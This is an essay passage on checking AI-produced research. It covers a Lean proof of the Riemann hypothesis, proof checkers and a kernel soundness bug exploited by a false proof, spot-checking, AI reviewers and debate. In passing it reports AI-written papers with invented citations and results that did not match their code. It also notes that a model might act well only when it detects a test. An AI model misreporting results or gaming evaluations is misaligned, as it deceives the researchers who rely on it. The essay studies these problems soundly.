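A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Their reasons were that the formal statement of the hypothesis was correct, dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, the code proved that exact statement, and several proof checkers had accepted the proof. The Xena Project, a blog about Lean, had set out these criteria eight days before Alpöge's announcement.

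The statement was unusually easy to check because Alpöge used the one already in Mathlib. In words, it is that every zero of the zeta function, other than 1 and the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one and the statement excludes that point. A reader also has to check Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll had described their work on both the statement and the definition in a peer-reviewed article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), sixteen months before anyone had a proof of the statement.

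News reports disagree about who confirmed the statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities issued one joint statement, which the Lean Focused Research Organisation, a non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed. Hindustan Times credits only the non-profit. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes independent confirmation by two organisations, and Understanding AI credits a group of independent mathematicians. Experts had vetted Mathlib's formal statement earlier. After the announcement, community members put that formal statement in a separate file and used two programs to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

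Two mathematicians also published their own checks. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all the files, ran several checkers and confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms. He also tested whether it led to other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which a wrongly stated hypothesis would probably not do. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the code separately and explained its five main theorems, which cover the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions (Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

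The table shows the main results from HeadTopics and Rubinstein.

| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Accepted all 175,187 files in Rubinstein's run |
| nanoda, written separately in another language | Accepted the proof in about 27 minutes 42 seconds in Sutherland's run |
| con-leche, which comes with a proof of its own reliability | Accepted the proof in about 3 minutes 15 seconds |
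| lean4lean, another separate checker | Accepted all the files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |

Sutherland had not finished all his checks when the communities made their announcement. On 22 November he was still running the official kernel on the full exported proof, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). The communities reported that the kernel had already accepted the export, presumably in someone else's run.

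Rubinstein used Anthropic's Claude Code to run his checks, so the company's AI helped both find and check the proof. This matters less than it might seem, because the checkers are ordinary programs and he published his scripts so that anyone could repeat the work.

### How much of the proof people understand

Alpöge does not fully understand his own proof. According to Mint, he wrote that he was publishing it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". The gaps in his understanding include higher-rank automorphic forms, a difficult subject the argument relies on (IBTimes UK, *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?*, 2026). He said he had steered the work towards the right approach but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

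His note gives some idea of the method. Mathematicians long ago proved a similar hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses the fact that a polynomial can be zero several times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude suggested imitating this repetition with a very long chain of constructions called theta lifts. An expert can learn something from this outline but couldn't reconstruct the proof from it.

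Alpöge later explained that he was joking when he said his work with Claude had produced 250,000 pages (Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*), but Mint and others reported the figure as fact. He also admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage" and expected that people could simplify the argument a great deal. A shortened version existed by 25 November, reportedly with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take about 210 hours, although each line may well be harder to follow.

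Rubinstein has begun a readable account with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The first draft, dated the day after the announcement, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality about prime powers and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it fully proves. A reader can see how the last part of the argument works but still has to rely on the Lean code for the rest.

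Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage, called the news amazing in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026). He still tells his students that the goal is understanding, and he thinks mathematicians who want to understand have much to look forward to. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

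The Lean code saved mathematicians a lot of time. They had a verdict on its 17 million lines within a day, but may need months to check a rival draft proof of more than 900 pages. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, announced that Alessandro Masullo had this draft, written without AI. Calegari thought Vakil should not have lent it his authority. According to thezvi, Masullo himself said it was far from ready. Mathematicians were still working through it when Understanding AI covered the story.

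### Checking without reading the whole proof

Computer scientists have found ways to check a claim that require even less reading. In an interactive proof, the checker asks questions that someone could answer reliably only if the claim were true. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He hides them behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would guess right twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. After twenty correct answers, he can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

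Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. László Babai proposed a related version in which Merlin, who has unlimited computing power but may be lying, tries to convince Arthur, who has little. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that Arthur can verify very hard claims by questioning Merlin. For example, he can confirm which player can force a win from a position in the game Hex on a very large board, even though he could never work through all the possible games.

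Checking a Lean proof is a simple case in which Merlin sends one message. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) tests AI systems this way. The AI system acts as Merlin and submits a single Lean file. Arthur runs a fixed version of Lean and rejects the file if the proof depends on any axiom, including the three standard ones.

The PCP theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and others proved in 1992, lets a checker read only a few bits of a proof. Spot checks don't work on an ordinary proof, because if one line in a million is wrong, someone who reads ten lines at random will almost certainly miss it. The author therefore rewrites the proof so that any mistake affects most of the text, for example by using polynomials. A list of 1,001 numbers determines a polynomial of degree at most 1,000, and two different polynomials of that degree can agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the author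 writes down the polynomial's values at a million points, changing one number in the original list changes at least 999,000 of them.

The full construction is much more complicated, but the theorem is simple to state. If a formal statement has a proof within a given maximum length, whoever wrote the proof can encode it so that it passes every test. If the statement has no such proof, anything submitted as one will fail each test at least half the time, so the chance of it passing twenty independent tests is below one in a million. Each test reads the same small number of bits, however long the proof is.

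A zero-knowledge proof convinces the checker that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. In 1986, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed how to do this for the claim that a particular map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. The person who knows the colouring shuffles the three colours at random and covers every country. The checker picks two neighbouring countries, and she uncovers them to show that their colours differ. She covers them and shuffles the colours again before each new round. He only sees two different colours in random order, so he learns nothing about how to colour the map. If she were bluffing, at least one pair of neighbours would match. On a map with 100 borders, he would have at least a 1% chance of catching her in each round, and she would survive 1,000 rounds less than once in 20,000 attempts.

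This works for theorems as well as maps. A computer can turn any formal statement, together with a limit on the length of its proof, into a map that can be coloured with three colours exactly when a proof within that limit exists. Anyone who has the proof can work out the colouring. If OpenAI had a Lean proof of its Yang–Mills result, which it kept private, it could in principle have convinced every mathematician that the proof was valid without showing it to them or revealing anything about why the theorem was true.

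These methods would have saved little time on the Riemann hypothesis, since con-leche read the entire proof in about three minutes. They would be more useful for proofs that take months of computing to check, or that their owners want to keep secret. All of these methods require a formal statement, so people would still have to check that the statement means what it should.

### The objections of DeMillo and Lipton

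DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis wrote their 1979 paper mainly against attempts to prove computer programs correct. They expected such proofs to be too long and dull for anyone to read, so no community of readers would find the mistakes. DeMillo and Lipton revived the argument in November 2026 with three objections to machine-checked mathematics.

**Specification.** Their first objection is that somebody has to get the definitions right. In the 1750s Leonhard Euler claimed that in any solid with flat faces, the number of corners plus the number of faces is two more than the number of edges. This is true of a cube, with 8 corners, 6 faces and 12 edges. But the difference is 4 for a cube with a smaller cubic hole sealed inside it, and 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame. Mathematicians needed about a century of counterexamples to find a definition for which the formula holds. A proof checker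 would have accepted a proof based on any definition they tried along the way, as long as the formula followed from it.

The best reply is that this problem affects all mathematics. It arose with Euler's formula in ordinary prose, and an author using Lean at least has to write the definition down where others can examine it. How serious the problem is depends on the subject. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had long since agreed on the definitions and put them in a shared library. The problem is much more serious for a result like the one about Connes's conjecture, which has 22 new definitions, and more serious still in a new field where nobody has settled on the right concepts. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026), on using AI to write long proofs in Lean, acknowledges that producing proofs is not enough to give mathematicians a formal library they can trust and reuse.

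DeMillo and Lipton also ask who checks the checker, and they have a recent example. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it, but it was false and exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after he reported it (*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). DeMillo and Lipton are right that the promise of "absolute correctness" on Lean's website is false.

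They are less convincing when they blame the failure on blind spots that the two checkers shared. According to the developers' release notes for Lean (2026), nanoda did not have the same bug. Kumar had combined the kernel bug with an unrelated one in nanoda, which someone had found and fixed shortly before. He therefore needed two separate bugs to fool two checkers, which is how independent checking should work, but he did find both. Breitner (2026) acknowledges in *Riemann con leche* that AI systems have become very good at finding such bugs, although he has yet to see one exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

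Breitner responded by writing con-leche, the checker that took about three minutes on the Riemann proof. It comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. This rules out the kind of bug that Kumar used. DeMillo and Lipton could still object that con-leche depends on a compiler and a computer that might be faulty. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can secretly corrupt the programs it builds. But many people ran different checkers, written in different languages, on the Riemann proof, and a hidden fault would have had to produce the same wrong answer in all of them.

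Another worry is that one false lemma in a shared library could spread, because anything follows from a contradiction. The danger is real, but such an error is easier to recover from than one in the ordinary literature. After fixing a checker, people can rerun it on the whole library and find every proof that fails. When a printed paper contains an error, someone has to trace by hand all the later papers that relied on it.

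A false proof could still survive for some time. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet on whether a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers within a year. Anyone who reviewed Kumar's disproof could see that it relied on a trick, but nobody will read 17 million lines to look for the same one. Catching an error in a very long proof therefore depends almost entirely on the checkers. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis wanted readers to criticize each proof, but people now largely criticize the checkers instead. Programmers have written 36 checkers and look for bugs in one another's work.

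**Utility.** DeMillo and Lipton doubt that an unreadable proof is any use, even if the definitions and the checker are perfect. They compare it to a single bit of information, since people learn from it only that the theorem is true. In the case of the Riemann hypothesis, which illustrates their point well, most mathematicians already believed the theorem, so they learned little from that bit. Mathematicians valued the problem largely because, as Tao said in March, they were fairly sure that solving it would require new mathematics or a new connection between distant subjects.

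Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true has some value even before anyone understands the proof. Hundreds of papers assume the hypothesis, and their conclusions are now theorems. In 1976, for instance, Gary Miller found a fast way to test whether a number is prime, but he could show that it always works only by assuming the generalised hypothesis, which Alpöge has now proved. This changes little in practice, because programmers already had fast tests with a negligible chance of error. DeMillo and Lipton add that good work based on a conjecture is interesting whether or not the conjecture is true.

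A proof becomes easier to understand once it has been checked. Someone who simplifies a long proof by hand may break it without noticing. With Lean, she can remove a section and run the checker again to see whether the rest still holds. This must have helped whoever cut 17 million lines to 76,000 in five days. Rubinstein can explain the end of the argument first and leave thirteen claims for later, because the Lean code gives him good reason to expect they are true. Experts are also more willing to spend months on a proof if they know it is correct.

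As a test, DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI developers to submit one result to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send somebody who can explain it and answer the audience's questions. Alpöge says he could not have answered every question about his proof in November. He says he wants to understand all of it and write it up for others to read.

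## Checking research that no proof checker can settle

A proof checker can settle a question only if somebody has written it as a formal statement, and most research cannot be written that way. For example, a biologist who claims that a drug slows a disease has to support the claim with measurements, experiments and arguments. Experts can check some of this evidence without reading all of it, but how much they have to read depends on the kind of evidence.

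### Scores, experiments, tests and arguments

The table sorts results by what a check can use.

| What a check can use | Example | What an expert still has to read | How a wrong claim can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable score | A faster way to train a language model | The scoring rules and the source of the test data | The model saw the test questions in training, or the score measures the wrong thing |
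| An experiment that others can repeat | A drug trial | The design of the experiment | The repeat has the same flaw in its design |
| Code with tests | A program that sorts customer records | The tests and a description of what users need | The tests leave out the case that fails |
| Only an argument | An explanation of why a method failed | All of it, and the main work it relies on | The reader finds a bad argument persuasive |

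A score usually saves the most reading. If an AI system reports that it can train a model in half the time, anyone can run its program, time it and test the trained model without knowing why the method works. An expert has to read only a few pages about the scoring and the data. Those pages matter a great deal, because the model may have memorised the answers if the test questions also appeared in the training data, a problem called leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting about 300 papers. They also examined studies in which machine learning seemed to predict civil wars much better than older statistical methods, and the advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors.

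Repeating an experiment takes more laboratory time than reading time. A successful repeat makes chance, carelessness and fraud less likely explanations for the result, but it can't correct a bad design. If patients can taste whether they were given the drug or a sugar pill, those who taste the drug may report feeling better because they expect to, and the same will happen in a second trial.

Many results cannot be repeated. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a study in which researchers requested the data and code behind 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%. In another study, a researcher tried to rebuild the methods of 255 machine-learning papers from the text alone and succeeded with 63.5%. AI agents can make these checks easier by saving all their code and logs as they work.

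Tests for code catch only the errors they check for. If a test for a sorting program checks only that the output is in alphabetical order, a program that deletes every record will pass, because an empty list is in order. An expert can find this gap in the test by reading it, and the test is usually much shorter than the program.

If a result rests only on an argument, an expert has to read the whole argument to check it. Most papers contain some reasoning of this kind, because even when anyone can reproduce the numbers, the authors still have to argue for what the numbers mean.

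### Two AI-written papers that experts rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents handle research that includes such arguments. They found two teams with papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave the central question of each paper to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it had been submitted to the conference. The answers were unpublished, so the agents could not look them up, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

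The agents surveyed the literature, fixed failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, with code to reproduce the results. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents finished both papers, but the reviewers rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

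In one paper, the agent studied whether researchers can control a language model's personality by adjusting its internal weights. It picked five traits, such as cheerful and verbose, and trained the model on text typical of each. It then measured the effect mainly by counting how often the model used words from a list associated with the trait. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute pointed out that this measure might be circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will naturally use more cheerful words. He also thought that the agent had no good reason for choosing those five traits and that it used too little training text. To find these faults, he had to read the agent's account of how it chose its traits, data and measures, which he described as dense and heavily hedged.

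The other paper was about how to detect when models that make predictions from tables of data become less accurate because new data differ from the old. The agent tried several warning signals from inside the model, found that they worked no better than simpler methods, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He also noticed that the paper and its appendix described the alarm differently. The agent's own detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones, where guessing would score 0.5. Nguyen recognised the detector as one that earlier researchers had published, which he could do only because he knew their papers.

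Rerunning the code would have revealed almost none of these faults. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misreported experiments in the final papers. The faults were in the choice of data and measures and in the conclusions, so finding them required someone who knew the field to read the papers. Kirgis and colleagues say that grading papers this closely takes days, compared with a median of five hours for an ordinary review.

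Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the project's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon automate AI research. The team did repeat the experiment on data tables with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failures, though newer models may do better.

### Larger samples of AI-written papers

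Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, collected many more reviews, though of papers written by a system their own company had built. The system wrote 166 papers about AI in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. Fifty-five volunteers, two of whom had helped develop the system, wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. They had to check each paper against its code, logs and raw output.

17.7% of the reviews gave a paper a score high enough for acceptance. Sixteen papers had an average score that high, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. The other two were among the 95 papers with at least two reviewers. Reviewers also flagged integrity problems in 39 papers, a category that included invented citations and results they couldn't verify. The volunteers left 26 papers unread. If each review took the usual five hours, they spent about 1,400 hours on the rest, more than three times as long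 as the system spent producing the papers.

AI-written papers may look better to readers who don't check the code and logs. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three AI agents write 39 computer science papers each. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference (5.42). AI reviewers that could also see the code and logs gave them 0.85 points less.

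Two of the researchers then inspected each paper together with its files. They found mismatches between the paper and its code or results in 5% of the papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code. They judged that none of the 117 papers would get into a top conference. Comparing a reported number with a log file takes little expertise, so this is an easy way to catch invented results. But it wouldn't have caught the circular measure that Africa found, because that agent had reported its word counts correctly.

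### Reading a random sample

When there are too many results to read, an expert can read some of them at random. Suppose an AI system produces 500 results, of which 10 are flawed, and she reads 50. She misses every flaw only if all 10 flawed results are among the 450 she doesn't read. The chance of that is

(450/500) × (449/499) × … × (441/491) ≈ 0.35,

so she has about a 65% chance of finding at least one flaw. To raise this to 95%, she would have to read about 130 results. At five hours each, reading 50 would take 250 hours and reading 130 would take 650, compared with 2,500 hours for the whole batch.

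Finding one flaw doesn't show that the other results are sound. On average, a random sample of 50 contains one of the 10 flawed results, which leaves nine in the batch, and a sample of 130 still leaves more than seven. To have a 95% chance of finding all 10, she would have to read 498 of the 500.

The sample gives her only a rough idea of how many flawed results remain. She has a 24% chance of finding exactly one flawed result if the batch contains three, and a 14% chance if it contains 30. If she finds none, she still can't be sure the batch has few flaws, because a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 5% of the time even if there were 27.

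These figures assume that she recognises every flaw she reads. If she notices only half of them, her chance of finding at least one flaw in 50 results falls from 65% to about 40%. But one flaw can lead her to others. If a result is wrong because of a faulty data set, she can search the other 450 for the same data set, though this won't help her find unrelated mistakes.

Reading a random sample works much better when many of the papers are flawed. Reviewers flagged 39 of the 140 papers that Tang and colleagues studied, so a reader who picked 10 at random would have about a 97% chance of including at least one flagged paper. An audit can therefore show that a source is unreliable far faster than it can establish that a particular result is sound.

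### Splitting a judgement into pieces

Experts can also save time by splitting up the review of a single result. Someone breaks the question "Is this paper sound?" into narrower ones, such as whether the test data appeared in the training data or whether a table matches the logs. Different people answer these, and someone combines the answers. Each person reads only a few pages, and non-experts can answer some of the questions.

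Starace and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *PaperBench*, a test of whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Working with the papers' authors, they divided the grading into 8,316 small requirements, more than 400 per paper. The requirements were specific enough for an AI grader to assess many of them, but people first had to understand each paper well enough to write the list.

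Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, give a rough idea of how long small judgements take. They split human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 individual criticisms. A scientist from the relevant field judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it mattered, then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours in all, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. With 36 criticisms per paper, that is 5.7 hours a paper, slightly more than an ordinary review takes. Splitting a judgement into smaller ones reduces the time each person needs, but not necessarily the total.

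A paper can also be unsound even when each piece of it looks sound. In the paper Nguyen rejected, a person checking one experiment at a time could have confirmed that the agent had run it, reported it honestly and admitted its limitations. But the paper wrongly concluded from a handful of failures that nothing could work. The organiser could add the question "Does the conclusion follow from the experiments?", but whoever answers it has to understand all the experiments, so most of the reading time saved is lost.

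Small doubts also add up. If an argument has 100 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 37%. Readers who each check one step could all reasonably approve it, and the argument would still probably contain an error. A reader who sees only one piece also can't easily notice that the paper leaves out something important.

### AI critics

An AI critic reads the whole paper and lists likely errors, so an expert can go straight to the suspicious passages. Litvak (2026) tested this in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* by planting 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 for about 30 cents a paper, and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

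The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a careful reader would wonder whether they had tried many measures and reported only the ones that worked. An AI judge decided which comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions, so the scores are approximate.

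The bigger gap in the experiment is that Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the 10 papers. Some of these probably identified real faults that were already in the papers, but an expert has to read each comment to find out. At nine and a half minutes each, assessing all 512 would take 81 hours, or about eight hours a paper, which is longer than an ordinary review. A critic therefore saves time only if the expert can dismiss most of its comments at a glance or if the critic lists the serious ones first.

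Kim and colleagues rated individual criticisms on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no human had raised. But AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer. They misunderstood the conventions of a subfield, lost track of material in long papers and exaggerated minor problems. They also repeated one another far more than human reviewers did, so adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might hope.

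AI critics already review papers on a large scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how AAAI, another large AI conference, produced AI reviews of its submissions in less than 24 hours. Kim and colleagues put the number at 22,977. In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and reviewers preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey was optional and measured opinions, so it doesn't show how many errors the AI reviews caught.

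Some developers instead judge an AI reviewer by whether its verdicts match people's. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), an automated reviewer agreed with human assessments about as well as human reviewers agree with one another. That isn't a high standard, because human reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, each rejected about half of those the other accepted.

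AI critics seem better at finding faults than at ranking them. The AI reviews in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues raised many of the same objections as Africa and Nguyen, including that the failure of six signals didn't show that every signal would fail. But the reviews mixed these with many minor complaints. The agents treated them all as equally important and added caveats when they needed to start again. An expert who had read the AI reviews first would have known where to look, but would still have had to decide which objections were fatal.

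The software researcher Monperrus takes the more radical view that AI systems should also do the checking, because people who have to check work produced at machine speed will end up approving it without really looking. He is probably right that a reviewer with fifty papers on her desk will check them less carefully. But if nobody looks for what the AI checker missed, people are trusting the checker, and they would not learn about omissions like the seven that every system overlooked.

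### Debate

Debate is meant to direct an expert's attention to the point that matters most. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, each attacks the other's argument, and a human judge decides which one won. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). They hoped it would be harder to defend a lie than to refute one. If a false argument has 100 steps, the honest system only has to point out a flawed one, and the judge can examine just that step. In theory, a judge with little time can settle very hard questions this way, much as a verifier with limited computing power can by questioning a powerful but untrusted prover.

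Suppose one system had defended the claim that no internal signal can detect a loss of accuracy. Its opponent could have replied that the agent had tried only six signals. The judge could have seen in a few minutes that this objection was serious, instead of spending days reviewing the paper. An AI reviewer did raise this objection, so current systems can sometimes find the right point to attack.

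Debate between AI systems has done fairly well in experiments with human judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories that only the AI systems could read. People who saw a debate answered 88% correctly, compared with 60% for people who saw no arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues found that people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after talking to one.

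Judging research is harder. In the experiment with stories, the judges could see which of the debaters' quotations came from the text. A judge of research could check a number against a log, but she has no passage to look up in a dispute over whether five traits are a fair sample of personality.

Debate can also fail when every step of a false argument looks sound. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater can build an argument so long that neither side knows where the mistake is. The honest debater can only say that there must be one somewhere. The judge examines a few steps, finds nothing wrong, and may side with the dishonest debater.

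Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. The second system can then express doubt about the whole argument without locating the mistake. The paper proves that an honest system can win such a debate without needing much more computing power than its opponent, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates. The proof also assumes that the judge can assess the smallest claims correctly. A careful layperson can check that a table matches a log file, but a judge has to know the earlier papers, as Nguyen did, to assess whether a detector is new.

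## Trusting results that nobody has checked

Even with audits, AI critics and debate, experts can't check everything, so people will rely on many results that only the author has examined. Trusting a result means relying on it because of its source (a person, a laboratory or an AI system) without checking it.

People also rely on one another when someone else has checked a result. Suppose a colleague of the network engineer runs a proof checker on the proof about her routing method and tells her that it passed. She is trusting him only about a simple fact, which anyone could confirm by running the program again. If he tells her instead that the laboratory behind the method has always been right before, she has a reason to trust the laboratory, but the proof could still contain a mistake that nobody has looked for.

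### Why scientists accept work they have not checked

In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. A person without the evidence still has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. But her reason is about that person and adds nothing to the case for the belief. If a second expert disagrees with the one she trusts, only the first expert's evidence counts against the second's.

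Hardwig also argued that refusing to defer to experts is often irrational, because a person who made up her own mind about everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than theirs.

Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and five groups in different places then searched more than two million photographs and found 47 events of the right kind. Many of the authors would not have known how the others had arrived at a particular number in the paper. Nobody could have done the experiment alone, and better methods would have made the result obsolete long before one person could finish. Hardwig added that scientists don't repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something about it looks suspicious.

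In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that members of such a team need one another to be truthful, competent and conscientious, as Kappel (2014) explains in *Believing on Trust*. He thought that colleagues in other specialties often couldn't confirm these qualities, and that self-interest wouldn't guarantee them because cheats too often escape detection. He concluded that a scientific community "has no alternative to trust". Kappel thinks trust can lead to knowledge if people are discriminating about whom they trust and withdraw that trust when they see signs of trouble. On this view, a physicist who would believe careless colleagues as readily as careful ones doesn't gain knowledge by trusting colleagues, even when they are right.

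Machery argues in *Science Without Trust* (2025) that scientists can work together without assuming that their colleagues' claims are well founded. They need only assume that a colleague is able to make well-founded claims and is trying to. A lost hiker will follow directions from an unsure stranger, but she will ask again when she meets somebody else. Machery calls this reliance instead of trust, although the hiker still acts on the stranger's word without checking it. His advice suits AI-written research quite well. A mathematician can explore the consequences of an unchecked theorem while staying ready to drop it, but a doctor who must choose a treatment today needs to know how likely the claim is to be true.

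### Whether an AI system can earn trust through its record

Scientists have reason to trust a colleague whose work they can't check. He may have been right for years, others in his field would probably notice if he were wrong, and he could lose his job for inventing data.

An AI system can build a track record much faster than a person can. A mathematician may publish three papers a year, while a company can give a model thousands of test problems in a day. If a system got 1% of its results wrong, it would have only about a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 correct results in a row are good evidence that it errs less than 1% of the time on questions of that kind. But refereeing 300 papers at five hours each would take 1,500 hours, which makes it tempting to use questions that a program can mark.

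A system's record on such questions may be a poor guide to its accuracy on harder ones. If a system answers 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, it scores 97% on a test where 95% of the questions are easy. Researchers will want it mainly for the hard questions, where it is wrong 40% of the time. People's records have the same weakness, but colleagues usually have a fair idea of what a person finds difficult. AI systems are more uneven. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran hundreds of experiments competently but drew conclusions that specialists rejected.

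A track record also applies to only one model. Its replacement may do better on average and still fail on questions the old model got right. OpenAI's October manuscripts came from a model it had not released, so outsiders had almost no record to go by. A company can run each new model on the old test questions, which takes computing and very little reading. But the test is less informative if the answers are in the new model's training data.

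More seriously, a good record may show only that a system is good at seeming reliable. Developers often train models by rewarding answers that human raters approve of. This teaches a model to avoid mistakes the raters can recognise, but it rewards a convincing wrong answer as much as a right one when they can't tell the difference. A system might also learn to behave well only when it detects a test, and its record would look just like an honest system's. People can make this harder by choosing at random which results to check, after the system has delivered them, but the system may still be able to tell which mistakes a checker would miss.

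Success can also lead people to stop checking. Machery quotes a senior scientist who discovered that a postdoctoral researcher in her group had invented his data. She had stopped reviewing his original data after seeing his exciting early results.

Penalties carry over to AI systems even less well than records do. An AI system that invents data has no career to lose, as a scientist does. The company behind it does have a reputation to protect, and OpenAI withdrew three faulty manuscripts within a day of publishing them. Concern for its reputation gives a company a reason to test its models, but it may not know which results are wrong, and it profits when people believe its models are reliable. Hardwig accepted that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert with a stake in the answer. He thought such a stake mattered less among experts, because they can test one another's arguments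 and will find out who is biased or dishonest. If he was right that self-interest does little to keep scientists honest, the lack of penalties for AI systems may matter little, but trust in their results would then depend heavily on having independent colleagues to test the arguments.

### How an author's name affects reviewers

Colleagues can expose a bad result only if they judge it for themselves. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how far reviewers do this. The team used a finance paper by two of its own members, Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 people to review it. The main comparison covers 313 reports from reviewers who had agreed to review the paper before seeing any author's name. Some then received a copy with Smith's name on it, some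 a copy with Inoua's, and the rest an anonymous copy.

Reviewers recommended rejecting the paper 23% of the time under Smith's name, 48% of the time when it was anonymous and 65% of the time under Inoua's. They also thought the same data supported the conclusions better when Smith was the named author.

It is sensible to expect good work from a Nobel laureate such as Smith. But a favourable review of his work partly reflects his reputation, so an editor who already trusts him and treats the review as new evidence counts that reputation twice.

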